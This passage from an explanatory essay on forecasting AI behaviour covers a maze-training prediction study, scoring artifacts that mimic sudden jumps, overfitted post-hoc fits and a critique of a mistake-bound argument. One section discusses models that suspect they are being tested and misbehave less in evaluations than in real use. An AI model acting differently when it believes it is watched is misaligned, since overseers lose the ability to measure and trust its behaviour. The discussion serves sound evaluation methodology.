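The method uses the same 57 constants for all the agents. Brown and Young fitted these constants to some training histories and tested them on others. They also fitted the constants to agents with one stage of training and predicted agents with two, then fitted them to mazes without distractors and predicted mazes with distractors. In every test the method had a lower loss than random guessing and four alternative models. This is a much better design than fitting a curve to all the data, because the two-stage histories are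 a different kind of history from those used in the fit.

An alternative version that treated the two training stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full version, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing which goals an agent trained on, and little from modelling their order. A version that considered only the last stage did clearly worse. Every agent had the same architecture and a single seed, so the study tested predictions on unseen training histories but not on unseen architectures.

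The maze study and the spillover contest differ most in what information the forecasters had. Brown and Young knew the relevant features in advance and could fit their constants to many agents from the same world, whereas contest entrants had to predict a table of changes without seeing any of it. The best forecasts in the spillover study also used measured results, which suggests that predictions about language models will improve faster with shared collections of training runs than with better verbal theories.

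### Jumps, late fits and missing measurements

A sudden improvement can come from the metric. Suppose that an answer has 20 tokens, that the grader accepts it only if all are right, and that the model's accuracy on each token rises steadily during training:

| Accuracy per token | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct answers | 0.004% | 0.08% | 1.2% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
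| Log-probability of the full answer, in nats | −10.2 | −7.1 | −4.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

The share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply, while the log-probability improves at every checkpoint. The jump matters to someone who needs complete answers, but it isn't evidence that the model switched from one solution to another.

Choosing between two answers can exaggerate a change even more. Suppose a model always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. If the log-odds of the right answer fall from 0.2 to −0.2 on every question, accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, even though the probability of the right answer falls only from 55% to 45%. An experimenter should therefore plot the probabilities as well as the score before looking for a phase transition. A jump that appears in both needs an explanation based on the model, not just the scoring method.

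A curve fitted after the result is known can be adjusted to match it. If a researcher compares a behaviour with 20 unrelated internal measurements, each with a 5% chance of a convincing match, there is a 64% chance that at least one will match. Picking the best of many forecasts can similarly exaggerate how good it is. If 16 equally good forecasts had independent errors of 0.03 in their scores, the winner would on average score about 0.05 above its true level. The break in OpenAI's loss record was also noticed only afterwards, so the two fitted lines will count as a forecast only for later models. The decay curve for the love of owls passed a stricter test, since it correctly predicted later generations of student models.

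**A toy model may depend on a quantity that nobody can measure in a large model.** The maze method needs the matrix $S$, which has 55 free entries for ten features. For 500 traits it would have about 125,000, and nobody knows which traits to include for a language model. Other theories depend on the complexity of a solution that training hasn't reached yet, or on the rate at which a strategy transfers between environments. A theory with unmeasured constants can fit any outcome, such as the failure to find reward-seeking in OLMo 3. Researchers can avoid this by stating in advance how to measure the constants and which values would contradict the theory.

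### When the model suspects a test

A forecast that holds in a test can fail in ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being evaluated. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Considering the possibility doesn't mean acting on it, but the potential error is large. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 0.1% of rollouts when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, the measured rate is

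$$0.96 \times 0.001 + 0.04 \times 0.05 \approx 0.3\%$$

If it has the same suspicion in only 10% of real conversations, the rate there is 4.5%, or 15 times as high.

Discarding the rollouts in which the model writes that it suspects a test is a poor solution. Only 4% would remain, so distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% would take nearly 39,000 rollouts instead of 1,550. The remaining rollouts might also be unusual, for instance because the tasks were easier, and a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. A better approach is to give the same task with more and fewer signs of a test and compare how often the behaviour occurs. If the rates differ, a forecast for real use also needs an estimate of how often users' requests look like tests.

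A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort comparisons between checkpoints. For example, longer reinforcement learning made OLMo 3 remark more often that it was being tested. If misbehaviour fell over the same period, the training might have improved the model or only made it more cautious in tests. An experimenter has to measure both misbehaviour and how often the model remarks on being tested before crediting the training with an improvement.

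### The argument from mistake bounds

Some theorists doubt that a general prediction of good behaviour is possible. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) bases its argument on online learning, a branch of learning theory that counts mistakes.

A learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions and finds out after each guess whether it was right. An opponent picks the questions and may choose any correct answers, as long as at least one rule from a known list fits all of them. The Littlestone dimension of the list is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. With 1,000 rules, a learner who always follows the majority of the remaining rules eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most nine mistakes.

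Spelda and Stritecky treat a model's safe responses to forbidden requests as the rules, and whether each token belongs in the safe response as the questions. The Littlestone dimension then sets the best worst-case limit on how many mistakes the model could make. But Manurangsi and Rubinstein had proved, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, that no algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the list. Spelda and Stritecky conclude from this that someone who can only prompt the model cannot predict whether a response will be safe until the model has written it. They consider this a benefit for safety because attackers face the same difficulty.

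The proof about the dimension is sound, but the conclusion about models is much weaker. An algorithm that fails on the hardest lists may work on others, and nobody has shown that the safe responses of a real model form one of the hard lists. Upper limits such as the nine mistakes above can also be easy to find, even if they are too loose to be useful for a long list. The number of mistakes is a poor measure of harm, because a harmless answer in different words differs from the preferred one in many tokens.

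In one of their demonstrations, Spelda and Stritecky chose a sentence from the Manurangsi and Rubinstein paper as the safe answer to a question about that paper, which they attached to the prompt. GPT-4o began its answer with exactly this sentence, as they had predicted, and so did Gemini 2.0 Flash. The theorem's conditions did not hold because the researchers knew the safe answer and controlled the context. In another prompt, a false hint led GPT-4o to the wrong answer. The demonstrations used only a few single prompts, so they illustrate the argument but don't show how often real requests are predictable.

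The strongest reason to keep making narrower predictions is that a failure rate is much easier to estimate than a worst case. Enough independent rollouts without a failure put a low upper bound on the failure rate for prompts from the same source, however complicated the set of safe responses may be. This bound does not cover the single worst prompt or an attacker who searches for it. The argument from mistake bounds casts doubt on a general method for certifying every response to every request in advance. It does not rule out forecasts that specify the model, the source of the prompts, the behaviour and the acceptable error, and that apply only while those conditions hold.
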